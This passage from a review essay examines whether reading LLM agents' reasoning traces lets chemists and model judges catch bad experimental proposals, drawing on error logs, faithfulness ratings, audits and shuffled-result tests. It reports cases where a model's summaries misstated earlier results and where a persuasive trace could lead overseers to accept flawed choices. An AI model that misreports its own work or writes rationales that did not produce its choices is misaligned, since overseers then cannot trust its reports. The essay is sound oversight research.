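The chemists' notes contain a smaller mistake of the same kind. They describe 1.5 mL of platinum solution with 0.5 mL of nanoCOF4 as a 15% loading, but the loading calculated from the stock concentrations and a platinum content of 48% is 11.5%. The 15% figure would be correct for nanoCOF1, which has a more dilute suspension, so the chemists may have used one nominal ratio for all four materials. The supplement lists errors by the model and the robot but has no list of human errors.

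### The supplement's error log

Yeow and colleagues list eight errors the model made. They call an error major if it affected later experiments and moderate if the model corrected it in the next batch.

| Where | What went wrong | Class | What a reader needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Treated the platinum salt as pure platinum | Major | The formula and the stock concentrations |
| Batch 1 | Compared the four nanoCOFs while also changing other amounts | Moderate | The proposed settings |
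| Batch 9 summary | Said that changes to ascorbic acid and SDS were untested, though batch 8 had tested them | Moderate | The earlier proposals |
| Batch 13 | Repeated batch 12 exactly | Moderate | The proposed settings |
| Batch 15 summary | Described the effect of small changes in the SDS dose as nearly flat, though 0.25 mL gave almost 50% less hydrogen than 0.5 mL | Major | The results |
| Batch 29 summary, branch 3b1 | Went back to 0.5 mL of platinum solution, although 1.25 mL was better with the shorter time under light | Major | The results |
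| Batch 30, branch 3b2 | Made the same mistake about platinum | Moderate | The results |
| Batch 32 summary, branch 3b2 | Made the same mistake about platinum | Moderate | The results |

None of these requires much interpretation of the model's reasoning. A reader or a short program could find the duplicated batch by comparing two lists of settings. The mistake about SDS is harder to notice because the rest of that summary is sound. The model didn't correct it until the summary of batch 19, four batches later.

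The classification is debatable in places. The error in the batch 32 summary led the model to use the wrong amount of platinum in every mixture of batch 33, the last batch, so it couldn't be corrected in a later one. The list also leaves out proposals that had no stated reason. In batch 23, for example, the model tested 3 mL of ascorbic acid for the first time, in four identical vials, without explaining why. The researchers noted this but didn't count it as an error.

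They also suggest causes for most of the errors. They think several came from a failure of the model's data analysis tool, sometimes combined with a history too long for the model to handle. Others could confirm the tool failures, since a failed call can leave a trace in the log. They suggest that the model may have been hallucinating when it made the SDS mistake, which describes the error without explaining it. They say the reason for the uneven comparison in batch 1 is hard to identify.

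Reading the logs while the campaign is still running lets people act on what they find. In branch 3b1, the error in the batch 29 summary affected all four remaining batches. In branch 3c, people monitored the model and restarted it when its analysis failed in batches 28, 31, 32 and 33. This stopped failed analyses from carrying over into the next batch, but it didn't lead to a better outcome overall, since the best mixture from 3c was the weakest of the three that the group remeasured.

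### How a model came to suggest TEMPO

One log came from a successful project in medicinal chemistry. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes how the company connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, a chemistry agent with an automated laboratory built by Molecule.one, to improve Chan–Lam coupling. This reaction joins carbon to nitrogen, but it gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds important in medicines.

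The system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists read the highest-ranked ones and picked four to test, including one to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Over two rounds and 10,080 reactions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials and got higher yields with 11 of them.

OpenAI released a "rewritten" version of the model's chain of thought. Project leader sjastrzebski of Molecule.one says it is abridged and 9,574 words long in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*. Readers therefore have an edited account, and sjastrzebski has an interest in the project's success.

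According to this commentary, the model's reasoning began with an idea about greener solvents, not with TEMPO as an additive, and moved on to a question about the reaction's mechanism. The chemists then told it to keep the same starting materials but explore other conditions. The model introduced TEMPO as a "mechanistic probe", a way to find out how the reaction works, and predicted that it was unlikely to raise the yield. In the experiments, TEMPO did raise the yield, unlike the other oxidants tested.

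OpenAI describes this somewhat differently, writing that the model suggested mild oxidants, including TEMPO, could improve the reaction. Both accounts may be true of different stages. But someone who knew only the result and OpenAI's summary would probably credit the model with more foresight than the record supports. Here, reading the record corrected an overly favourable view of a success, which reading the records of failed runs can't do.

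sjastrzebski argues that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO low priority and missed the discovery. That is plausible given the doubts in the model's reasoning, but nobody tested it by running the system with fewer experiments.

The chemists' largest correction was to rule out the solvent DMSO from the experimental plan, because they were concerned that it might react with the stronger oxidants included for comparison. They decided this before the experiments, so the results could not have influenced them. sjastrzebski finds the mechanistic hypotheses plausible but the reasoning sometimes unclear or simplistic.

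Four outside chemists also judged the work novel. They reviewed the preprint, so their approval applies to the chemistry and not to the reasoning record. Laboratory tests disproved one of the four proposals the chemists had picked.

### Reading with the result already known

In the Liverpool simulations, the researchers knew which runs had failed before they opened the logs. They were looking for an explanation, and readers can nearly always find one in a long log. The o3 run with the catalyst sweep contained 59 hypotheses. If each had an independent 5% chance of including a noticeable mistake, there would be about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one, regardless of how well the run ended.

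Successful runs do contain such mistakes. Cissé and colleagues describe an o3 run with one experiment per batch that reached the optimum in experiment 150. The model largely ignored salt until experiment 31. After experiment 37 it used more than 4 mg of catalyst for 88 experiments, though the best amount is 4 mg. It made no progress from experiment 57 to 98. Shortly after experiment 127 it wrote that 1.25 mL of salt was optimal and 1.0 mL slightly worse, but the best mixture contains 1.0 mL. If the budget had run out at experiment 98, the run would have ended at 25.5 µmol/h, and a reader could easily have blamed the failure on the model's repeated use of high catalyst doses.

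A researcher can't tell whether a fault predicts failure without knowing how often it occurs in good runs. Suppose one run in 20 ends badly and every bad run has vague hypotheses. If half of the good runs also have them, only about 10% of runs with vague hypotheses end badly, compared with 5% of all runs. If only one good run in 20 has them, the figure is 51%, which makes vagueness a useful warning. Cissé and colleagues don't report checking the successful runs for the faults they found in the poor ones, so their cases don't establish whether those faults are useful warnings.

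In a fairer test, chemists would read a mix of logs from good and poor runs, all cut off at, say, experiment 50, and predict which runs would end badly. They would still see the early results, but not the final outcome.

Some differences in success rates may be due to chance. For example, o3 with BO reached the optimum in 2 of 20 runs with good hints and 4 of 20 without any. The researchers attributed this to a hint that the amount of catalyst should exceed 4 mg. The hint probably did affect the model's choices, since the model tended to propose more than 4 mg throughout those runs. But the difference in success is well within what chance would produce (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.66).

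Time also limits how thoroughly experts can check the logs. The Liverpool simulation study has 624 logs in its repository, and the paper doesn't say how long anyone spent reading them. In the laboratory study, the chemists' planning time included one 2.5-hour entry for going through data and logs, but no separate figure for checking the model. At 240 words a minute, reading the abridged TEMPO record once, without checking anything, would take 40 minutes. If the Liverpool logs were similarly long, reading all 624 would take about 416 hours. The average gpt-5 run without BO finished in 75 minutes, so one person checking the reasoning properly would struggle to keep up with even a single simulated run.

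### From suspicion to evidence

Expert reading is most reliable for faults that the reader can confirm by pointing to the record, such as random points in place of planned ones, missing hints, duplicated batches, wrong unit conversions and amounts that don't match the rationale. Two careful readers would agree on any of these after looking at the relevant lines, but the published catalyst sweep and the backspin hypothesis suggest that they may not look. False claims about past results are nearly as easy to confirm if the reader has the results table and takes the time to use it.

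Reading a log can only suggest why a run ended badly, or what the agent would have done without a particular belief. The researchers checked one such suggestion against the settings the agent proposed. While reading 40 logs, they noticed that gpt-5 had picked up a remark in their 2020 paper about dropping salt from the search, and they suspected that the model used too little salt when they attached the paper. The best mixtures from the 20 runs with the paper contained 0.34 mL of salt solution on average, compared with 0.96 mL in the runs without it.

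When they attached the laboratory results as well as the paper, the average amount of salt rose to 0.98 mL and 13 of 20 runs reached the optimum. This fits the explanation, but the model could also have copied the best mixture from those results. Removing only the sentences about salt from the attached paper would test the explanation more directly.

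## Ratings and audits of many traces

Scoring hundreds of traces with one scheme can show how common a fault is and whether it also occurs in successful runs, provided the scorers don't know how each run ended. The scores must also measure what they are supposed to measure, which is harder to establish.

### What a "faithful" rating measures

*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a language model that the research organisation FutureHouse trained to answer chemistry problems with a molecule or a reaction. It answers single questions, such as how to change a molecule to make it more soluble, and doesn't run a design loop. Five people each rated 15 of its traces and were paid $10 a trace. Three had PhDs in organic chemistry, one was a PhD candidate in that field, and one had a PhD in chemical engineering.

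The raters said how far they agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Genuineness:** nothing in the trace is contrived or performative.
- **Faithful:** the model based its answer on the trace alone and made no "sudden leaps of judgment".
- **Exploration:** the trace contains non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the reasoning is "generally coherent" and proceeds logically from the question to the answer.

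The "faithful" statement combines the claim that the answer follows from the trace with the claim that the trace produced the answer. A rater who knows the chemistry can check the first by looking for jumps to a conclusion, but can't check the second by reading the trace. In one published trace, ether0 works out the structure of azaleatin, a plant compound, and calls it "Quercetin-C" because it doesn't seem to know the real name. If the model had instead recognised the molecule from its training data and then written out a derivation, a rater could have given the same high score. The rating therefore measures apparent faithfulness, which is how well the answer follows from the text.

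Another experiment by the same group gives some evidence on whether the reasoning affects the answers, though only for whole tasks. They trained a second version of the model on the same answers with the reasoning removed. It did worse on most tasks, so the reasoning generally seems to help. The reasoning had no clear benefit for editing solubility or completing partial molecules, so a coherent trace on those tasks may have contributed little to the answer.

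Ratings of reasoning can also fall as accuracy rises. In its first training stage, ether0 learned to imitate condensed reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1. Narayanan and colleagues kept traces that ended in wrong answers, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of problems on many tasks. After this stage, a model judge rated nearly all of ether0's reasoning "GREAT", although its accuracy was often very low. The next stage rewarded correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose, but the judge's ratings fell as invented chemicals, nonsense formatting and stray Arabic text appeared in the traces.

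FutureHouse then removed poorly rated traces from the data for the next training stage, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points. Readable reasoning and correct answers are therefore at least somewhat related. But selecting training data partly for reasoning that reads well should also have raised the chemists' ratings, whether or not the answers depended on the text.

### Whether better scores go with better experiments

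*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) scored the reasoning of agents that run a design loop. Each agent had to identify which of 20 possible mechanisms explained how a catalyst turned a starting material (the substrate) into a product. It had five experiments and chose the initial concentrations of substrate, catalyst and product for each. A simulator returned noisy measurements, and fitting software showed the agent how well each mechanism matched all the data so far.

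Accuracy was the share of 200 simulated reactions for which the true mechanism fitted best after five experiments. Because the software did the fitting, an agent could improve its accuracy only by choosing better experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both a version of BO and a fixed design that spaced the five experiments evenly. The other seven models did not clearly beat the fixed design.

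Kuroki and colleagues scored four steps in each trace from 0 to 2, with 0 for a step that was missing or wrong:

| Step | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief update | Some of the best-fitting mechanisms are missing or in the wrong order | The trace names the right mechanisms |
| Hypothesis discrimination | It separates only broad families, such as activation and deactivation | It identifies the reaction steps or catalyst states that differ |
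| Experiment design | The experiment is only loosely related to that difference | The experiment tests the difference directly |
| Predictive reasoning | The prediction is vague, such as "should increase rate" | It predicts a different observable result for each mechanism |

For example, two traces on the same reaction both correctly narrowed the mechanisms to the same four, including two in which the catalyst must first activate and one in which a second substrate molecule has to bind. In the better trace, the model proposed starving the reaction of substrate, and predicted that the reaction would stall if it needed the second molecule but continue if the catalyst had activated. In the other, it proposed adding product to see whether the system would "reset", which has little to do with the difference it had just described. This trace scored 2 on the first two steps and 1 on the others.

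GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,200 traces, 120 from each of ten models, without being told which model wrote each one. Scores that a judge gave to its own traces were excluded. Nearly all the models did well on belief update, but they differed widely on experiment design and predictive reasoning. Models with higher average scores on these two steps tended to be more accurate, with rank correlations of 0.92 for experiment design (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00) and 0.74 for predictive reasoning (0.22 to 0.96).

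Two chemists from the authors' laboratory then scored 60 of the traces, six per model, without seeing the judges' scores. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means two scorers put the traces or models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Comparison | Predictive reasoning: models | Predictive reasoning: single traces | Experiment design: models | Experiment design: single traces |
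|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist 1 and the judges | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Chemist 2 and the judges | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| The two chemists | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Agreement was mostly higher for scores averaged by model than for single traces, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual scores. But an operator deciding whether to run the next batch has only one trace. On experiment design, the step closest to that decision, the judges agreed with the chemists less than the chemists agreed with each other.

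The check also included few bad traces. Both judges gave 2 for experiment design in 21 of the 48 traces that neither judge had written, and each chemist gave those 21 an average of 1.95. But none of the 48 received 0 from both judges, so the study can't show whether the scores would identify a really poor design.

Kuroki and colleagues gave nine of the models explicit instructions to work through the four steps. The average score for predictive reasoning rose for all nine, but accuracy did not clearly improve. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 percentage points to a gain of 4.5, and every 95% interval included zero. The intervals don't rule out small improvements in some models, but an operator who adds such instructions to a prompt shouldn't take the more detailed log as evidence that the choices are better.

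### How often agents ignore evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report the largest audit of scientific agents so far. It covered more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains, from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

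The analysis of reasoning used 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates and commitments in each trace, then drew links between them, such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or "this evidence contradicts it". The researchers searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. One pattern is ignored evidence, where a result has no link to any later step. Another is revision after refutation, where evidence led the agent to replace its hypothesis.

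Across all the traces, 68% contained ignored evidence, 53% had a hypothesis that the agent never tested, and 26% had a revision after refutation. The models differed considerably:

| Pattern found in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested hypothesis | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
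| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No revision of any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude had the highest rate of ignored evidence, yet it was the best-performing model. One likely reason for the high rate is that Claude made more tool calls. A trace counts if it contains any ignored evidence, so an agent that collects more results has more chances to leave one unused. If an agent overlooked 10% of its results at random, a trace with four results would have a 34% chance of containing ignored evidence, and a trace with 16 would have an 81% chance. The same 10% rate could produce figures as different as those for GPT-OSS and Claude.

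Some ignored results may not have needed discussion. The rate was 82% in routine workflows but 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. In a routine workflow, many results may only confirm that a step has finished, and a competent chemist would move on without comment.

The revision figure is a share of all traces, many of which may have contained no contradiction, so it doesn't show that agents kept their beliefs in 74% of the cases where evidence contradicted them. Claude's traces were more likely to contain a revision after refutation (41%) than an unresolved contradiction (23%), while for GPT-4o the two were about equally common. The share of contradictions that led to a revision would be a better measure, but it can't be calculated from these percentages.

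A more basic limitation is that the coding scheme would count a result as ignored if an agent used it without mentioning it. Claude was instructed to draw only links that the text explicitly supports, and to leave out any it was unsure of. The ether0 ratings have the opposite problem, since text that looks connected to the answer may have had no effect on it.

Three experts reviewed the coding of 25 traces. They agreed with one another on 92.6% of the items and with Claude on 95.7%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.067:

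κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa this low implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement, because the reviewers marked almost everything as correct. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted version that sets chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.85. That is reasonable evidence that disagreements were rare, but not that the reviewers found the same errors. One reviewer rejected about 56 of the 433 links between steps, while another rejected one.

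The reviewers also seem to have judged labels and links that Claude had already made. That can reveal a wrong link, but ignored evidence shows up as a missing link, so the review provides little evidence of whether the 68% is accurate.

### Locating the failure when the true cause is known

Researchers can tell whether an agent misused its evidence only if they know what the evidence implied. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, built simulated organisms for which they could calculate this. Each has 20 invented genes that switch one another on and off, three external signals and three measurable traits. A hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity, pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range.

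The agent can block or boost genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It has to name the fault after at most 31 experiments, before it can propose a treatment. This order prevents the agent from finding a treatment that works and then basing its diagnosis on that treatment.

The table shows average scores on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis earns half credit if it names the right gene or signal but the wrong kind of fault.

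| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |

A good result is weak evidence that an agent's rationale was right. Because genes form a network, an agent can cure an organism it has misdiagnosed. If a stuck gene overstimulates a second gene, suppressing the second may restore the organism's traits without fixing the first. Similarly, an agent trying to maximise hydrogen production could choose an ingredient that raises the rate for a different reason from the one it gives.

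Gogleva and colleagues looked for the cause of the wrong diagnoses in 420 sessions, one for each combination of seven models and 60 organisms. They first checked whether the agents had run too few experiments. Models that ran more experiments diagnosed better on average, but this pattern disappeared among sessions of the same model. Sessions with more experiments than their model's median reached the correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for those with fewer.

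This is also a reason for caution about the correlations in *Beyond Accuracy*, which compare models, whereas an operator needs to compare traces from one model. A model whose traces score well may be better at choosing experiments, but its best-scoring traces don't necessarily contain its best choices.

Missing information couldn't explain the errors either. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the agent could have identified the fault with the experiments available. In 43 organisms, the initial symptoms also fitted at least one other fault that an experiment could distinguish from the true one. The agents chose such experiments only slightly more often than random selection would have (24.1% against 19.2%). They still ran at least one in 91% of sessions, usually well before committing to a diagnosis, but their diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

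In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments, still diagnosed a fault in G008, and then proposed a treatment that worked.

To find out which step had failed, the researchers gave all seven models the same 43 experimental logs, nearly all of them from sessions by Opus 4.6, with different amounts of help:

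| Help given with the log | Correct answers, range across models |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes, and the result each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes only | 51–74% |
| None | 37–77% |

The models could find and interpret the decisive result in a log of about 22 experiments when they were told what each possible cause predicted. Every model did worse without these predictions, so the main difficulty was working them out. The models also tended to read too much into weak evidence. When two causes predicted almost the same result, they correctly called a single observation uninformative in only 30–53% of cases.

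These findings expose a gap in the scoring scheme for predictive reasoning, which gives full marks for a specific prediction about each mechanism even if the predictions are wrong. The judges never saw how informative the experiment turned out to be. If models fail when working out predictions, a trace with specific but wrong predictions could earn the top score.

A human reading the log would face the same difficulty as the models. To recognize that G008 was the wrong diagnosis, the reader would need to know what a fault in G008 would do under each experiment. The researchers could calculate that only because they had built the network.

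Pushing the true culprit both up and down was a promising sign of a good diagnosis. Agents that had done so diagnosed it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction and none when they hadn't tested it. But a reader who doesn't know the culprit can only check whether the agent tested its own suspect in both directions, and the agent that blamed G008 had done so. The testing also may not have caused the correct diagnoses, because agents that already suspect the right gene may be more likely to test it thoroughly.

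Each model saw each organism only once, so the study can't show whether a second run would have reached the same wrong diagnosis.

### Errors that every run repeats

Operators sometimes deal with run-to-run variability by running the agent several times and trusting the choices the runs agree on. A 2026 medical study shows how this can fail. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. They could compare the results with an existing published analysis of the same data, including its code.

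The researchers used Claude in three modes, from ordinary chat to a largely autonomous assistant, on three tasks: proposing research questions, writing and carrying out a statistical plan, and carrying out a plan the researchers had written. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs, all in separate sessions.

All nine plans that Claude wrote named the right statistical methods, but some of the code was wrong, and the quality of a plan did not predict whether its code would be correct. The errors concerned details such as which patients to include and which variables belonged in a formula, and within a mode they recurred identically in independent repeats. The written results matched the code's logs in nearly all runs, so a reader who compared the two would usually have missed the errors in the code.

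Agreement between runs is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose a choice has one right and one wrong answer, and each run is wrong 20% of the time. Three independent runs would all be right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so when they agreed, they would be right 98% of the time. Now suppose the model misunderstands 20% of problems and makes the same mistake on them in every run. The three runs would always agree, but they would be right 80% of the time, the same as a single run.

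Runs of one agent share a model, a prompt and often the same attached files, so there is a real risk that they agree because of a shared error or bias. In the Liverpool campaign, for example, the platinum error recurred in several restarts that had no results in common. The risk also applies to model judges. The two judges in the planning benchmark ranked the ten models almost identically, but they could share a bias toward a certain style of explanation.

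Disagreement between runs is more informative. If two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. In experiment design, disagreement is weaker evidence of an error, because two different batches may both be worth running.

### A trial of whether the trace helps

If the log lets an expert catch bad choices, experts who read it should catch more of them than experts who see only the proposals and the data. None of the studies of experiment-proposing agents described so far makes this comparison. Ether0's raters and the chemists in the planning benchmark all saw the reasoning, and nobody had planted errors for them to find.

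Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring error detection, although their agent analysed data rather than proposing experiments. An experienced analyst compared each run's numbers with the published ones and read the code closely where they differed. The analyst therefore found the errors by using a known answer, which a chemist working on a new reaction doesn't have.

A trial could use a simulated reaction, for which the organisers can calculate how good each proposal is. They would collect perhaps 40 proposals and plant faults in half of them. Each fault has to affect the proposed experiment, because a fault added only to the text would be unfair to experts who don't see the text. For example, the organisers could give the model a false platinum content and let it write the reasoning and choose the doses. The trace would then build on the error, as it would in a real campaign.

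The faults should require different checks to detect. Some proposals could rest on wrong chemistry, others on a false claim about earlier results, and others on a design that can't test the stated hypothesis. The organisers should judge each proposal by what was known when the agent made it, because a badly reasoned experiment can still give a good result by luck.

Each chemist would see every proposal once, in one of three forms:

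- The settings and the table of earlier results.
- The same, with a short rationale.
- The same, with the full trace.

The forms would rotate so that every proposal appeared equally often in each. The chemists wouldn't know which proposals were faulty, how many there were or how the run ended. They would decide whether to run each experiment, and they would explain any rejection. Their explanations would show whether they had found the planted fault or objected to something else. The organisers would also record the time taken.

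The trial has to measure both the faulty proposals that chemists reject and the sound ones. A persuasive trace might make them approve more of everything. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates this from a real improvement in judgement:

d′ = z(share of faulty proposals rejected) − z(share of sound proposals rejected)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the readers are better at telling faulty proposals from sound ones. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look:

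| What the chemists see | Faulty proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| A trace that mainly persuades | 45% | 18% | 0.79 |
| A trace that helps | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |

With the persuasive trace, chemists would be no better at telling good proposals from bad ones, but they would over-rely on the trace and accept 55% of the faulty proposals instead of 40%. Researchers could mistake this over-reliance for a benefit if they measured only whether the chemists found the trace useful, or how many good experiments they approved.

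Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the faults caught, with 80% power, requires about 152 judgements of faulty proposals in each condition. Twenty-four chemists who each read 40 proposals would provide 160 such judgements per condition. At 15 minutes per proposal, each chemist would spend 10 hours, for a total of 240 hours. At the $10 that FutureHouse paid per trace, the 960 judgements would cost $9,600. The study would probably need more judgements than this, because judgements by the same chemist, or of the same proposal, tend to be alike.

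Planting faults in half the proposals keeps the trial small, but it may make faults far more common than they are in practice. If only 5% of an agent's proposals were faulty, chemists who rejected 75% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones would be wrong in about five of every six rejections. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a rejection. Asking the model to explain or revise a proposal takes minutes, but stopping a robot each time could be worse than running the occasional bad experiment.

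## Changing the data or the stated reason to see whether the choice changes

A rationale such as "salt has raised the rate, so the next batch adds more salt" implies something about the agent as well as about the reaction. If salt had lowered the rate, the agent should have proposed something else. Researchers can test this by altering the recorded results and asking the agent again. They can also leave the results alone and alter the reason, or leave the agent alone and alter the experiment. These tests answer different questions:

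| What the researcher changes | What runs again | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| The results in the agent's history | The agent | The results affect its choices |
| A belief supplied in the prompt | The agent | The supplied belief affects its choices |
| A reason the agent wrote itself | The agent, from that point on | That text affected what followed |
| The ingredient or setting that a reason names | The experiment | The reason is true of the experiment |

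The third test comes closest to checking whether a rationale is faithful, meaning that it names what produced the choice.

Run-to-run variability complicates the first three tests, because the agent might have chosen differently anyway. Suppose an agent adds disilicate in 70% of restarts from a given history, and in 30% once a researcher removes the evidence for it. One restart of each kind would show the expected change (disilicate before, none after) 49% of the time, but would also show it 21% of the time if removing the evidence had no effect. An operator therefore learns very little from replaying a choice once with altered data. With 20 restarts of each kind, a typical result would be 14 against 6, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.03).

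### Shuffled results

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) altered the results given to an existing agent that designs gene experiments. The agent had to find genes that, when switched off, change some property of human cells, such as how much of the immune signal interleukin-2 the cells make. Each of the five datasets has measurements for more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 count as hits. In each of five rounds, the agent picked 128 genes and then saw the results.

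In the shuffled version, the software gave each tested gene another gene's result. The agent saw the same genes and the same set of values, but the values no longer carried any information about the genes. The table lists the average number of hits across the five datasets, with five runs on each.

| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
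| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

True results gave more hits in only 6 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models picked genes from prior knowledge and did not use the feedback.

The results contained useful information. Linear UCB, a simple statistical method that scores candidates by predicted value and uncertainty, found 45.2 hits on average when it used Llama's internal representation of each gene, and 54.0 when it used Qwen's. It had no other information about the genes, so it must have learned more from the results than the agents did.

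Qwen is the least informative case because even with true results it didn't beat random selection, which found 30.3 hits, so there was no advantage for shuffling to remove. Claude clearly did better than random selection, and its score held up when the results were shuffled, which fits the explanation that it relied on prior knowledge of the genes.

However, the number of hits only indirectly measures whether the results changed the choices. An agent might react to shuffled results by picking different genes that happen to include just as many hits. A more direct test would check whether the gene lists chosen with true and shuffled results differ more than the lists from two runs with true results.

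### A newer model that used its results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, report the opposite result with a newer model. Their agents searched a library of about 8,000 genes, using data from microscope images of cells in which researchers had switched off one gene at a time. A gene was a hit if switching it off changed a given image feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus in one stain, with p below 0.05. Each agent picked 100 genes per round for ten rounds. The team ran every agent ten times on each of ten features.

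| What the agent saw | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hits with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | not tested | 18.4 |
| True results | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True results, other affected features and a running list of hypotheses | not tested | 31.4 |

Random selection found 11.0 hits, and a Gaussian-process method found 19.5. Sonnet 4.6 found 10.9 more hits with true results than with shuffled ones (p = 0.003). Wainrib and colleagues treated each feature as one observation, so with ten features their test can't produce a p-value much below 0.003.

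The effect of false results is the most convincing evidence that the model used the results it was given. On four of the ten features, Sonnet 4.6 found 26% to 41% fewer hits with shuffled results than with none, which wouldn't happen if it ignored them. Wainrib and colleagues think the false hits led the model to pursue unproductive families of genes.

Shuffled results also made repeated runs less alike. The standard deviation between runs, averaged over the ten features, was 2.6 hits with no results, 3.1 with true results and 3.8 with shuffled results. Some of the variation with shuffled results probably comes from differences between the random shuffles.

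The reasoning traces fit the change in behaviour. With true results, the model used terms for protein complexes, families and subunits 7.9 times per round, compared with 2.3 times without results. After one hit in a protein complex, it would test the other members. But the prompt encouraged this by listing the most common opening letters among the names of successful genes and instructing the model to look for similar names. The traces may therefore partly reflect the instructions, and some of the gain may come from the hint, which Gupta and colleagues' shuffled test doesn't seem to have included.

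The older model, Sonnet 4.5, gained only 1.7 hits from true results, which was not a significant difference (1.7 is the difference between the averages in the results section, but the abstract gives 0.8). One reason is that it often named genes that were not in the library, which the software replaced with random genes. With true results, 45% of its proposals were not in the library, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6.

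A rough calculation suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have used the results too. If the random replacements produced 1.1 hits per 100, as random selection did, the model's own valid choices produced about 3.1 hits per 100 with results and 2.5 without. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.1 and 2.1. The comparison is crude because an agent that makes fewer valid choices may test only its best ideas. Even so, a count of hits would not show whether a model ignores its results or can't turn its conclusions into valid experiments.

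### A Bayesian reference for beliefs and choices

In their study of seven biochemical datasets, Akke and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about the best options in two ways. They had another language model infer the beliefs from the traces, and they also estimated them from how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. Across 13,484 traces, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.76.

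The agreement suggests that what a model writes about its options usually indicates fairly well what it will propose. It doesn't show that the writing caused the proposal, because a model that chose first and then described its choice accurately would produce the same correlation.

They then compared the beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next change of mind, because if it expected its belief to rise, it would already have raised it. The expected next belief therefore equals the current one:

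E[ p(t+1) | p(t) ] = p(t)

To test this, Akke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in belief plotted against the belief before it. An ideal agent would have a slope of zero. A negative slope means high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the agent kept jumping to 95% when the evidence supported only 80%. A positive slope means the agent holds on to its earlier views. Measurement error in the beliefs also produces a negative slope, so the researchers corrected for it. The corrected slope was still negative for every kind of prompt and at every step, which indicates the models overreacted to new results.

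An agent can overreact to results and still search in the wrong places. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of traces, but the strength of that stated aim was almost unrelated to how new or rare the proposed experiments were. Explicitly telling the models to explore did not change any measure of exploration.

To find out why the proposals stayed so close to past experiments, the researchers removed the list of those experiments from the prompt. The agent could still use the data through a statistical tool that recommended candidates. The experiments it then chose were more uncertain, about as uncertain as those a standard statistical method picked, and its stated aim of exploring predicted its choices better. The list was therefore at least part of the reason the search stayed local. Some of the change may be mechanical, since an agent that depends on a statistical tool for its data is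 likely to choose more as the tool does. The effect on performance was too variable to measure.

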